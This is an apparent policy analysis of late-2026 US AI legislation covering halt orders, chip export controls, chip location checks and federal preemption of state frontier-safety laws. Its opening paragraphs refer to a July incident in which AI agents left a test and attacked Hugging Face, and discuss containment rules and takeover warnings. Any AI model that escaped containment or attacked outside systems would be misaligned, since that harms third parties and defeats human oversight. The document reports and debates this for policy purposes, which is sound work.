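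Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure, but it might not have covered the incident either. It applies only to systems that companies offer to third parties, and only to incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing." Lieu could argue that the agents had left the test by the time they attacked Hugging Face, but the bill would still exclude a model that had not been released. He wants the bill passed before January 3. If it lapses, he could reintroduce it without these limits, and his position as House Democratic caucus chair from January would help him promote it.

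### Whether the threshold comes too late

Critics of a catastrophic threshold can point out that July's agents showed a dangerous ability without causing a catastrophe. If the government can halt a model only when a disaster is imminent, it may have to ignore the early failures that best predict one. Amodei warned in September that a group of agents could take control of "the entire internet" within six to 12 months. If he is right, a disaster could come very soon after the first clear evidence.

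The bill makes this problem worse by not defining "material" or "impending." A risk must be material, but the bill doesn't set a minimum probability. If a model has a 1 percent chance of causing 10,000 deaths, the expected toll is 100 deaths, but a cautious secretary might think 1 percent is too low to be material. "Impending" could mean within hours or within months. An attack almost certain to kill 40 people falls below the threshold no matter how soon it is expected.

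Lowering the threshold would not by itself make officials act sooner. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, the FAA estimated that a flaw in the plane could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. The agency had the legal power to ground the planes but underestimated the need, so it warned pilots and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. A second crash killed 157 people less than five months later, and the FAA grounded the planes three days after that.

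A low threshold would also be dangerous if an official were too eager to halt models. Testers can probably find a way around any current model's safeguards, so a rule that let officials halt a model for one such weakness would let them halt nearly every model. The June suspension is a good argument for a high threshold when an order would take a product away from its customers.

The argument for waiting is much weaker when the order would stop only an internal test. Congress could let officials pause the test or internal use involved in a loss of control for perhaps 14 days, while the developer showed that it had fixed its containment. This would have been a suitable response in July, without affecting OpenAI's customers. The corrective orders in Trahan's November revisions could serve a similar purpose if they applied to tests.

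Preventing the escape would be better still. Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who cosponsored the bill, wants to add rules on containing models because of the Hugging Face incident. These rules would apply before anyone had to decide whether a catastrophe was imminent.

### Political misuse and refusal to act

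An administration could use a provisional order to halt a developer's main product, or privately threaten to do so, to punish the developer for criticizing it or refusing a contract. The president can fire the commerce secretary at will, and the secretary appoints the under secretary and can choose the hearing officer. Forty-five days is a long time for a new model when competitors may release better ones within months.

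Recent events make it reasonable to worry about political misuse of this power, although they don't prove it has happened. The administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February and suspended its models in June. But the government cited national security for the June order, and Anthropic itself attributed the order to a misunderstanding.

Section 8 contains some protection against abuse. The secretary must send every order and the basis for it to four congressional committees within three days, and must publish final orders. From January, Democrats will control those committees while a Trump appointee runs the Commerce Department, so an unjustified order would quickly face hostile questions. This protection would be much weaker if one party controlled both Congress and the White House.

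A better safeguard would be to let the secretary act alone for a week and require a judge's approval for anything longer. The FDA can similarly detain a suspect medical device for up to 30 days, which gives it time to ask a court to seize the product. An AI law could use a shorter period because a frontier model loses its commercial value faster than a medical device does. It could also let the judge see classified evidence in private, so that officials would have no need to avoid the court to protect secrets.

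A secretary can also show political favoritism by doing nothing, which is harder to prevent. Section 8 says the secretary "may" issue an order but doesn't require one, even after an independent verification organization (IVO) refers an imminent danger. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts generally can't review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. A secretary who shared Trump's preference for self-policing could therefore ignore every warning about a friendly company's model. Congress could at least require the secretary to answer each referral in writing within 48 hours and send the answer to the same committees. Letting state attorneys general ask the court for a temporary order would go further, but developers would object that 50 officials could then try to halt the same model.

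## Rules on chips and computing power

An order to halt a model binds its developer but not someone running a downloaded copy. Anyone can copy a model's weights for almost nothing, whereas training a model past the 10^26 threshold takes about 100,000 advanced chips running for a month. Some lawmakers therefore want to regulate the hardware. Nvidia designs most of the chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the best ones, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Officials can count chips, license their sale and inspect the data centers that hold them.

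### Four kinds of hardware rule

| Rule | What it does | Main bills | Effect on how developers build AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Export limit** | Requires a license to send chips or chipmaking tools to some countries, or bans it | AI OVERWATCH Act, MATCH Act | None |
| **Location check** | Shows whether an exported chip has gone to a forbidden country | Chip Security Act | None |
| **Customer check** | Makes chip sellers and cloud providers identify their customers | S. 5616 | None directly |
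| **Approved software only** | Makes a chip refuse to run anything else | None | Direct, if approval requires safety |

Export limits and location checks are national security measures meant to keep computing power from China's military and AI companies. Neither requires American developers to test their models for safety, but both could help safety indirectly. If fewer foreign companies can train frontier models, fewer such models will come from developers that American law doesn't cover. A longer lead over China would also make it easier for American developers to wait for test results, though none of the chip bills would require them to wait.

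Customer checks mainly serve national security too, but they could help enforce a design rule by identifying who is renting enough computing power to train a frontier model. Only a chip that blocks unapproved software would itself enforce a safety standard.

### Three chip bills in the defense package

In early December 2026, the AI OVERWATCH Act, the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act were closer to becoming law than any bill on frontier model safety. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from the Office of Senator Banks, reported in July that all three would be in a package of amendments to the Senate's fiscal 2027 defense bill. The version the House passed had no comparable provisions, but by December 3 negotiators had the approvals they needed to keep the Senate's. According to Eastland, the three bills had changed little by then.

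A year earlier, Nvidia had won a similar fight over the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip companies offer their products to American customers before selling abroad. Negotiators left the act out of that year's defense bill, according to MeriTalk's *NDAA Drops AI Moratorium, TMF Renewal, but Packs Major Cyber Provisions*. Eastland writes that Nvidia led the lobbying against it with White House support.

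Nvidia's position was weaker in late 2026. Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer based in Singapore, was accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China.

Trump could still veto the defense bill. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution says in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that the president would have to sign the bill with almost anything in it because he wants the military spending. West is probably right, although Trump vetoed the 2020 defense bill.

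Negotiators had not published the combined text by December 4. The most detailed public versions of two of the bills are amendments that House members proposed in June, and the final wording may differ.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act

In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act that month. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025) compares the bill to congressional oversight of arms sales. Mast's committee approved it 42 to 2 in January (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, 2026).

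Mast's June text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), sorts chips by "total processing performance," which is roughly the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. The H200 scores about 15,800. Nvidia's B200, from the newer Blackwell generation, scores about 36,000.

The Commerce Department would have to refuse every license to send a chip scoring 21,000 or more to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or Cuba. For chips that first went on sale after January 1, 2026, the limit would be 4,800, which would stop Nvidia from designing a new H200-class chip for China. Commerce could license less powerful data center chips, including the H200, but would have to send Congress the proposed license at least 30 days before approving it. It would also have to certify that the chips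 would not support the buying country's military or reduce the supply for Americans.

Congress could block a license by enacting a joint resolution within those 30 days. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, notes that Congress has reviewed arms sales this way since 1976. But Congress has never blocked an arms sale with a joint resolution. The president can veto the resolution, and the Constitution gives him ten days, not counting Sundays, to decide. If he took all ten, Congress would have less than three weeks to pass the resolution, and would then need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto.

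The notice requirement may be more useful than the power to block. Lau and colleagues report that in November Mast released records showing that Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 11, though none had shipped by that date. The total included 150,000 chips for Tencent, which the Pentagon now lists as a Chinese military company. If those were all H200s in one cluster, Tencent could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 19 days. Under Mast's bill, Congress would have seen each license before Commerce approved it.

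The June text would also cancel existing licenses and freeze new ones until 14 days after the commerce secretary sends Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. It sets no deadline for the strategy, so the secretary could end the freeze within weeks or prolong it for years.

Accounts of the latest version differ. Eastland reports a ban on Blackwell-class chips lasting at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe a permanent ban on sales of the most advanced chips and on remote access to them. The June text has no end date but would eventually let officials change the performance limits. A similar provision in the latest version might explain why the accounts differ.

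### The MATCH Act

Banning chip sales has less effect if China can buy the machines to make its own. The MATCH Act, sponsored in the Senate by Nebraska Republican Pete Ricketts, would press allied countries to stop selling those machines to China, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). American officials would first negotiate with the allies, and if the talks failed, the administration would apply American controls to foreign companies such as ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron.

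An earlier version of the bill would have barred these companies from servicing restricted machines already in China. Negotiators softened this, and the companies would now need American permission, according to Eastland. Chipmaking machines need regular maintenance, so withholding it could reduce China's output sooner than a ban on new sales. The cost would fall heavily on ASML, which expects about 20 percent of this year's revenue to come from China.

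### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act is meant to detect smugglers who get around export limits by buying chips through a company in a permitted country. The version introduced in Congress in May 2025 would have required exported chips to have location verification within 180 days of enactment. A committee approved a revised version 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025).

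Another U.S. House of Representatives *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), from Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga in June, is more flexible. The Commerce Department would study the options and issue a final rule within a year of enactment. The department could accept on-site audits, sworn inventories from trusted American companies, or electronic location checks. The rule would cover only data center chips outside the United States, so it would not help officials find a secret training run inside the country.

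The text says it does not direct Commerce to require kill switches, hardware changes or geofencing, which disables a chip outside an approved area. That doesn't forbid these controls, and another clause preserves Commerce's other powers to enforce export law. A company that wants protection from a future kill-switch rule would need an explicit ban.

### Checking a chip's location by signal delay

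An electronic location check can use the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result, which proves which chip answered. If the round trip takes time *t* and the signal travels at speed *v*, the chip's distance *d* from the server satisfies:

*d* ≤ *v* × *t* / 2

Light covers 300 km in a millisecond. If the chip's answer reaches the server after 10 milliseconds, the signal had at most five milliseconds to travel each way, so the chip is no more than 1,500 km away, whatever the type of connection. If the signal went through optical fiber, where light covers only about 200 km in a millisecond, the limit is about 1,000 km.

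Network delays make the chip look farther away than it is, because equipment along the route slows signals and cables rarely run straight. Suppose the server is in Singapore, more than 1,900 km from China's Hainan island. A reply within 10 milliseconds rules out Hainan and the Chinese mainland. If congestion adds five milliseconds, the limit grows to 2,250 km and no longer rules out Hainan. The server can reduce this problem by repeating the test and using the shortest delay.

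A slow answer proves little because a smuggler can add delay, but a fast one is strong evidence that the chip is nearby because no signal can travel faster than light. The method works less well near a border. If a server is 150 km from the Chinese border, a chip beside it must answer in under one millisecond to show that it isn't in China, and ordinary network equipment can use up much of that time. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, the Georgetown research center, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best.

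The test also shows only where the chip was when it answered, so someone could pass a check on Monday and ship the chip to China on Tuesday. The chip would fail the next check or not answer, but a chip that doesn't answer may just be broken or unplugged. Huizenga's text would let Commerce require reports of failed checks after allowing reasonable time for repairs. Inspectors could then visit the site. A more skilled smuggler might extract the chip's secret key and have a computer in Singapore answer for a chip in Shanghai.

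Nvidia already has software for such checks. On November 30 it said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence program. The program estimates chips' locations from server data and signal delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia says the program covers more than 100,000 chips.

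That is good evidence that tracking is feasible, but not that it stops smuggling, because smugglers will try to avoid or deceive the software. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company gave no penalties for ignoring it. A statute could set a start date and penalties.

### Customer checks and S. 5616

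Even a perfect location check can't show who is using a chip. A Chinese developer can rent computing power from a data center in Malaysia without importing anything. Since November 19, a Commerce rule has required licenses for certain chip shipments to overseas data centers that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Kasanmascheff reports. A data center operator may also need a license to start serving such a company with chips the operator already has. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, would give Commerce explicit authority to license remote access. That would strengthen the rule's legal basis, because Commerce has previously advised that using software on a remote server generally isn't an export.

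S. 5616, the lapsed 2024 bill that would also have created an AI review office, took a broader approach. Its Senate text would have required chip sellers and cloud providers to collect each foreign customer's name, internet address, true owners and place of use, and to report customers who might threaten national security.

The bill's definitions left a large loophole because the checks applied only to "foreign persons," and any company organized under American law counted as a US person. A Chinese developer could therefore have set up a Delaware subsidiary and rented chips through it, and the cloud provider would not have had to ask who owned the subsidiary. The bill also set no minimum purchase, so a provider would have had to investigate a foreign student renting one small server. Congress could fix both problems by requiring providers to check the owners of any customer, American or foreign,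 that buys enough computing to train a large model.

S. 5616 would also have required owners of very large data centers to report each site's location and owner, but not what anyone trained there. The threshold was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second, equal to about 100,000 H100 chips at the precision commonly used for training. A developer could have avoided using a reported site by splitting a training run between two smaller ones. Inspectors enforcing a license or a pause could still have used the reports to decide which sites to check first.

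### Russell's safety-checking hardware

In July 2023 Stuart Russell proposed a much stronger control to the Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Computers normally run any program unless something identifies it as dangerous. Russell wanted them to run a program only after the hardware had checked a proof that it was safe. Because the check would be built into the chip, someone who stole a model couldn't avoid it by changing the software, and making chips without the check would take a huge investment.

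The idea has a precedent in software. In 1996 the computer scientists George Necula and Peter Lee demonstrated "proof-carrying code" with small programs that sort network traffic. Each program came with a proof that it wouldn't touch forbidden parts of the computer's memory, and the receiving computer checked the proof in a few milliseconds. Russell's idea is plausible for hardware because checking a proof is usually easy, even when finding one is very hard.

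Unlike memory safety, the safety of a frontier model has no exact definition, so it is unclear what a proof would have to show. An AI chip mostly multiplies large tables of numbers, and the multiplications look much the same whether the model is designing a vaccine or a toxin. If Congress required Russell's chips now, they would have to block every frontier model because none could be proven safe.

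A weaker version is possible with existing methods. Phones and game consoles already block software that lacks an approved digital signature, and an AI chip could do the same. In 2025 James Petrie and colleagues published a design that would add a secure processor and a tamper-resistant enclosure to AI chips so that the chips could enforce agreed rules. But a signature proves only that someone approved the program, so the chip would enforce whatever standard that person used. People have also repeatedly broken similar protections on phones and consoles.

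None of the chip bills would require a control over all software. Such a control would also give whoever held the signing keys enormous power over American companies.

### Nvidia's objections and the evidence

Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, testified to the same subcommittee on September 12, 2023. He described AI as software limited by its training and inputs, and called uncontrollable general AI science fiction. He accepted stricter licensing for AI services in high-risk sectors, which put him closer to supporters of sector rules. He also said no country or company controlled a chokepoint in AI development, because foreign developers could turn to other suppliers.

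Later events have weakened that last claim. Chinese companies sought hundreds of thousands of American chips in 2026, and smuggling would make little sense if local chips were just as good. But Dally was right that controls encourage alternatives. In 2025 China's government discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market, and promoted domestic chips.

Nvidia objects to built-in controls mainly on security grounds. In August 2025 its security chief, David Reber, wrote that kill switches and secret access would be a gift to hackers. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1993 government design for encrypted telephones that let officials recover the encryption keys. A researcher soon found a flaw in it.

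Reber's argument is convincing against kill switches, because one stolen key might let an attacker disable thousands of chips that hospitals and banks rely on. His argument is much weaker against a simple location check, since signing a random number gives an attacker no way to shut the chip down. Fleet Intelligence carries a somewhat greater risk because it sends equipment data to an Nvidia cloud service, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). A breach there could reveal where customers keep their chips. Commerce could limit the damage by requiring only the data needed to verify location.

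Controls could also reduce American companies' sales. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips sold to China and nearby markets in the three months ending in October, Eastland reports. Tracking may deter buyers in permitted countries. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible hidden controls in the H20, citing American proposals to track chips. Huizenga's text partly addresses this concern by letting Commerce waive the requirements if they unduly burden American competitiveness and several other conditions are met.

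Better algorithms are a longer-term problem for these rules. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 model in 2024 with about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a twelfth of what Meta used for its largest Llama 3.1 model, and got comparable results. Epoch AI has estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of language performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer with an eighth of its rival's computing power could match the rival's current model in two years.

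Supporters of export controls can reply that American companies will use the better algorithms too, and will still be ahead. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. This is good evidence that export limits can preserve a lead, but much weaker support for relying on them for safety. If a model needs a certain level of ability to help someone make a pathogen, developers with few chips will eventually reach that level as training takes less computing power, even if American companies have far better models by then.

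## Federal rules and state laws

Only the federal government can control exports, but states can regulate how companies build and use AI, and several already do. Congress can block state regulation through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Even when a federal statute doesn't mention the states, courts will set aside a state rule if a company can't obey it without breaking federal law, or if the rule obstructs Congress's purpose.

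A federal floor is a minimum that states can exceed, while a federal ceiling stops them from requiring more. Suppose a developer learns that it lost control of a frontier model and that someone was injured as a result. New York's and Illinois's laws on frontier models give developers 72 hours to report such an incident. The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would have allowed 15 days, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. If the federal deadline were a floor, the developer would still have to tell New York within 72 hours. If it were a ceiling, New York couldn't enforce its deadline, and officials might not hear of the incident for two weeks.

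Preemption affects design rules more than sector rules, because most recent proposals would bar states from regulating how companies build models but let them regulate how people use AI. If Congress set a weak design rule and made it a ceiling, no state could require more. But Republicans want preemption in return for federal design rules. Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that preempted state AI laws before he persuaded Trahan, according to the legal research group LawAI.

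### From a moratorium to a narrower trade

In 2025, House Republicans made the first attempt to block state AI laws by putting a 10-year moratorium on them into Trump's tax and spending bill. The moratorium covered AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems, so it would have blocked state rules on use as well as design, and it contained no federal safety rules to put in their place. Senators tried a five-year compromise, but on July 1 they voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, and Ted Cruz, who had championed it, voted with the majority.

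Trump and House Majority Leader Steve Scalise tried again in November to ban state AI regulation, this time through the annual defense bill, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025). Negotiators left the ban out of the bill.

Trump then acted without Congress. His executive order of December 11, 2025, created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some of the money in a federal broadband program. A president can't repeal a state law by order, so the task force has to persuade judges that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal statute.

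In July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement that treats state laws like Colorado's 2024 AI Act as preempted where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. The privacy group EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC's objection is strong because a policy statement doesn't bind judges.

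Federal pressure may change state law without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its AI act in May 2026 with a version that relies mainly on notices, while lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI were pending. Colorado had postponed the act before the order, so the lawsuits weren't the only reason for the change. In February the White House had written to the Utah Senate's majority leader that a Republican's frontier safety bill was "unfixable." The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it failed in the Senate.

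In its legislative framework of March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard." Such a standard, combined with the White House's preference for relying on existing agencies, could leave frontier models with almost no binding safety rules. Trahan told Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, that preemption without a meaningful federal standard "is a moratorium" and that she wouldn't support it.

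With the June draft, Trahan tried to offer a better trade. It would have stopped states from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years and, in exchange, created federal duties on safety plans, audits and incident reports. States could still have regulated what happens after a model is released. Trahan wanted the preemption clause to expire so that Congress would have to review whether the law was working. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) lists what California would have lost, according to her office: a law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, part of a law on watermarking AI content, and its frontier safety law.

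Opponents included the AFL-CIO, the country's largest federation of labor unions. The Democrats who lead a House commission on AI, among them Ted Lieu, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue."

### What section 9 would displace

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, has a narrower preemption clause. Section 9 would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). States could still regulate the use of AI, protect minors, set rules for their own purchases and enforce general laws that don't target AI developers. California's laws on training data and watermarks would probably survive, because neither is about catastrophic risk. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had criticized preemption in the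 June draft, backed the bill after the sponsors narrowed the clause, according to a release collected by Capitol Releases.

The clause targets three state laws: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. CSIS finds that they share core priorities, and all three require the largest frontier developers to publish safety plans. The table shows the main duties the clause could affect.

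| State duty | Where | FRONTIER Act, July | Under section 9 | If the act were a floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Publish a safety plan** | All three | Required of large developers | Lost | Kept where stricter |
| **Report incidents** | California in 15 days; New York and Illinois in 72 hours | 72 hours | Lost | California's deadline lost; other duties kept where stricter |
| **Outside audit** | Illinois | Required of large developers | Lost | Kept where stricter |
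| **Protect whistleblowers** | California and Illinois | None | Probably kept | Kept |

The public would gain something from this exchange. The July bill covers stolen model weights even if nobody has been hurt, while the state laws generally require developers to report only after actual harm. The bill would also license auditors to judge whether the largest companies' safeguards are adequate, which none of the three states does.

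But the federal bill would remove duties that some companies now have. California requires a safety plan from frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The federal bill would require one only from those that have also spent $1 billion on AI over three years. A software company with $2 billion in yearly revenue that had spent $800 million on AI over three years, including one frontier training run, would need a plan under California law but not under the federal bill. Section 9 would stop California from requiring one.

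The bill would also leave a year in which neither state nor federal law required plans from large developers. Section 9, which would end the states' power to require plans, has no delayed start, so it would take effect when the president signed the bill. Large developers would then have a year to publish their federal plans. Congress could avoid this gap by letting each state duty stand until the matching federal duty begins.

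The word "new" could cause a different problem. The California, New York and Illinois laws would survive if it means obligations that a state adds after the act passes, but not if it means any obligation beyond the federal ones. A section-by-section summary from Rep. Trahan's office lists all three laws as the clause's targets, but a judge who relied mainly on the bill's text might not follow it. Congress could settle the question by deleting "new".

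The clause could also leave in place state rules that are harsher than the ones it removes. A state law that banned the release of models with certain dangerous capabilities would not be a disclosure, audit or reporting rule, so section 9 doesn't clearly cover it. Developers would argue that such a ban obstructs the federal system, and a court might agree. If the court disagreed, a state could forbid a release but couldn't require a developer to publish its safety plan. Trahan's office explains that section 9 matches preemption to the functions the act takes over. That principle is sensible, but it wouldn't give developers the single set of rules they want.

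The June draft had a three-year limit. Section 9, the July clause, covers less but would last until Congress changed it. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose frontier bill the White House opposed, objected in December even to a three-year freeze, calling three years "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

### Rules on building and rules on use

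Separating rules on building a model from rules on using it works well in simple cases. A duty to publish a summary of training data concerns building, and a duty to tell job applicants that software screened them concerns use. Fiefia's bill, HB 286, covers both. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill would have required large frontier developers to publish a safety plan, and those with popular chatbots that children might use to publish a child protection plan as well. Section 9 would block the requirement for a safety plan but not the one for a child protection plan, even though the same engineers might carry out both plans by retraining the same model.

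Chatbot rules are hard to classify even when they have one purpose. Suppose a state required companies to test whether a chatbot encourages suicidal users, fix any chatbot that does, and tell the state if the fix later fails. A company could retrain the model, which is part of building it, or add a filter to the finished product, in which case the law looks more like a rule on use. Under the June draft, a court might have upheld the law for a company that used a filter and struck it down for one that had to retrain.

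Section 9 avoids some of this trouble by listing subjects instead of stages. The testing and repair duties would probably survive, because one person's suicide isn't a catastrophic risk as the bill defines it. The reporting duty might not, because the bill's third area includes any "material failure of a safety mitigation" and covers any AI model, not only frontier models. Since the bill protects state laws on minors, Utah could require a report when the safeguard failed a 17-year-old but perhaps not when it failed an 18-year-old. The federal reporting duty wouldn't cover either failure unless it also counted as a critical safety incident involving a frontier model.

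The bill's definition of a developer adds to the uncertainty because it excludes only a company that is "solely a deployer" of a model, meaning one that offers or uses the model without having built it. OpenAI builds its models and also runs ChatGPT, so it would count as a developer. States could still regulate deployment by "deployers," a word the bill doesn't define, but OpenAI could argue that a rule on ChatGPT actually regulates development. A bank using OpenAI's model couldn't make that argument. Congress could fix this by stating that a company is a deployer whenever it offers a product to the public, even if it also built the model.

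### The case for one national rule

A developer usually trains a frontier model once and offers it across the country. If one state requires a change to the model, making that change for everyone may be the cheapest way to comply, so California's legislature can end up setting a rule for people who can't vote in California. Obernolte and Trahan argued in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that the risks of AI don't stop at state lines. Federal officials also have classified information and weapons specialists that states lack. These are good reasons for Congress to write rules on catastrophic risk, but they don't show that those rules must prevent states from setting stricter ones.

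The argument for a ceiling is mainly about cost. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, warned at a December 1 panel that states may define AI products differently. He also pointed to online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while limiting the data they can collect to do it. He expects small businesses to suffer most, and some services to leave states where compliance is too difficult.

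Those burdens are real, but section 9 would do little to reduce them. Small businesses mostly face state rules on hiring, privacy and chatbots, which the bill would preserve. The laws it would displace apply to a few rich developers and resemble one another. A developer facing deadlines of 15 days and 72 hours can meet both by sending every report within 72 hours.

Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that estimate is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption.

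Federal taxes take roughly 17 percent of national output, so $561 billion in revenue implies about $3.3 trillion in additional output over the decade, a little under 1 percent of the total. State laws would have to slow adoption substantially to reduce output that much, and CCIA assumed the size of the effect instead of measuring it. The estimate also predates the FRONTIER Act by eight months. Wagener counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, few of which concern catastrophic risk, so section 9 would leave most of them in force. The estimate is therefore very weak evidence for section 9.

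### The states' case

In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze. They warned that technology companies would use the clause in court to challenge state laws it was never meant to cover. The chatbot example shows how a company might do this. A company could delay a state law for years even if it eventually lost.

Medical device law gives them some reason to worry. In 1976 Congress barred states from imposing device requirements that differ from federal ones. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that this bar also blocked many lawsuits by patients injured by devices the Food and Drug Administration had approved, because a jury verdict can amount to a state requirement. Section 9's protection for general laws should keep ordinary negligence suits from being blocked in the same way, but it might not protect a state law that created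 a right to sue AI developers in particular.

States also argue that they act when Congress doesn't. In about a year, three state legislatures passed frontier safety laws while Congress passed none. Fiefia calls the states "laboratories of democracy," and the federal bills partly support this. The June draft had California's 15-day reporting deadline, and the July bill has the 72-hour deadline that New York and Illinois chose. If Congress had imposed the 2025 moratorium, the drafters of these bills would have had fewer state laws to copy.

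The argument is weaker for catastrophic risks than for everyday harms. A state can compare two hiring laws by looking at who gets hired, but it can't wait for a pandemic to find out which safety plan prevents one. Fiefia himself would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and wants states to keep responsibility for children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. Yet he plans to reintroduce his Utah bill, which covers frontier models. The two positions are compatible if states act only until Congress does.

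Enforcement is a better reason to keep state laws, because a commerce secretary could neglect the FRONTIER Act. State attorneys general could still enforce the federal minimum requirements, but if the new under secretary wrote weak requirements, a federal ceiling would prevent states from adding stronger ones in the areas it covers.

### Trahan's floor

On November 19, Trahan released a summary of changes that would make section 9 a floor, so that state laws more protective than the federal one would remain in force. She hadn't released the full text by the end of the month.

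The text will have to explain how to compare state and federal laws. A state might require developers to report more kinds of incidents than federal law does but give them longer to file. If a court compared the laws as a whole, it would have to decide whether broader coverage was worth the delay. Comparing each requirement separately would be easier. The state's longer list would stand, and the federal deadline would apply to any incident on both lists. Federal health privacy rules already work much like this. They preserve "more stringent" state provisions and define that phrase.

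A federal floor would give developers little of the uniformity they want, because it would mostly remove state laws they already satisfied by obeying the federal law. Alan Butler of EPIC thinks Congress can get uniformity by matching the strongest state protections, so that states have less reason to go further. Congress could also let one federal report satisfy every state that requires the same facts. California's law already lets state officials accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule if that rule is at least as strict.

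These options would reduce paperwork but wouldn't stop a state from adding requirements later. Some Senate Republicans may insist on a ceiling for state requirements, and Democrats will need at least four Republican votes to end debate. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank that supports preemption, argued in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026) that delay makes an agreement harder, because each new state law gives another legislature something to defend. At the December 1 panel, Fiefia and Butler did not expect Congress to enact a comprehensive AI law within a year, and Schruers doubted that any federal law would be comprehensive. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, two days before the new Congress convenes.
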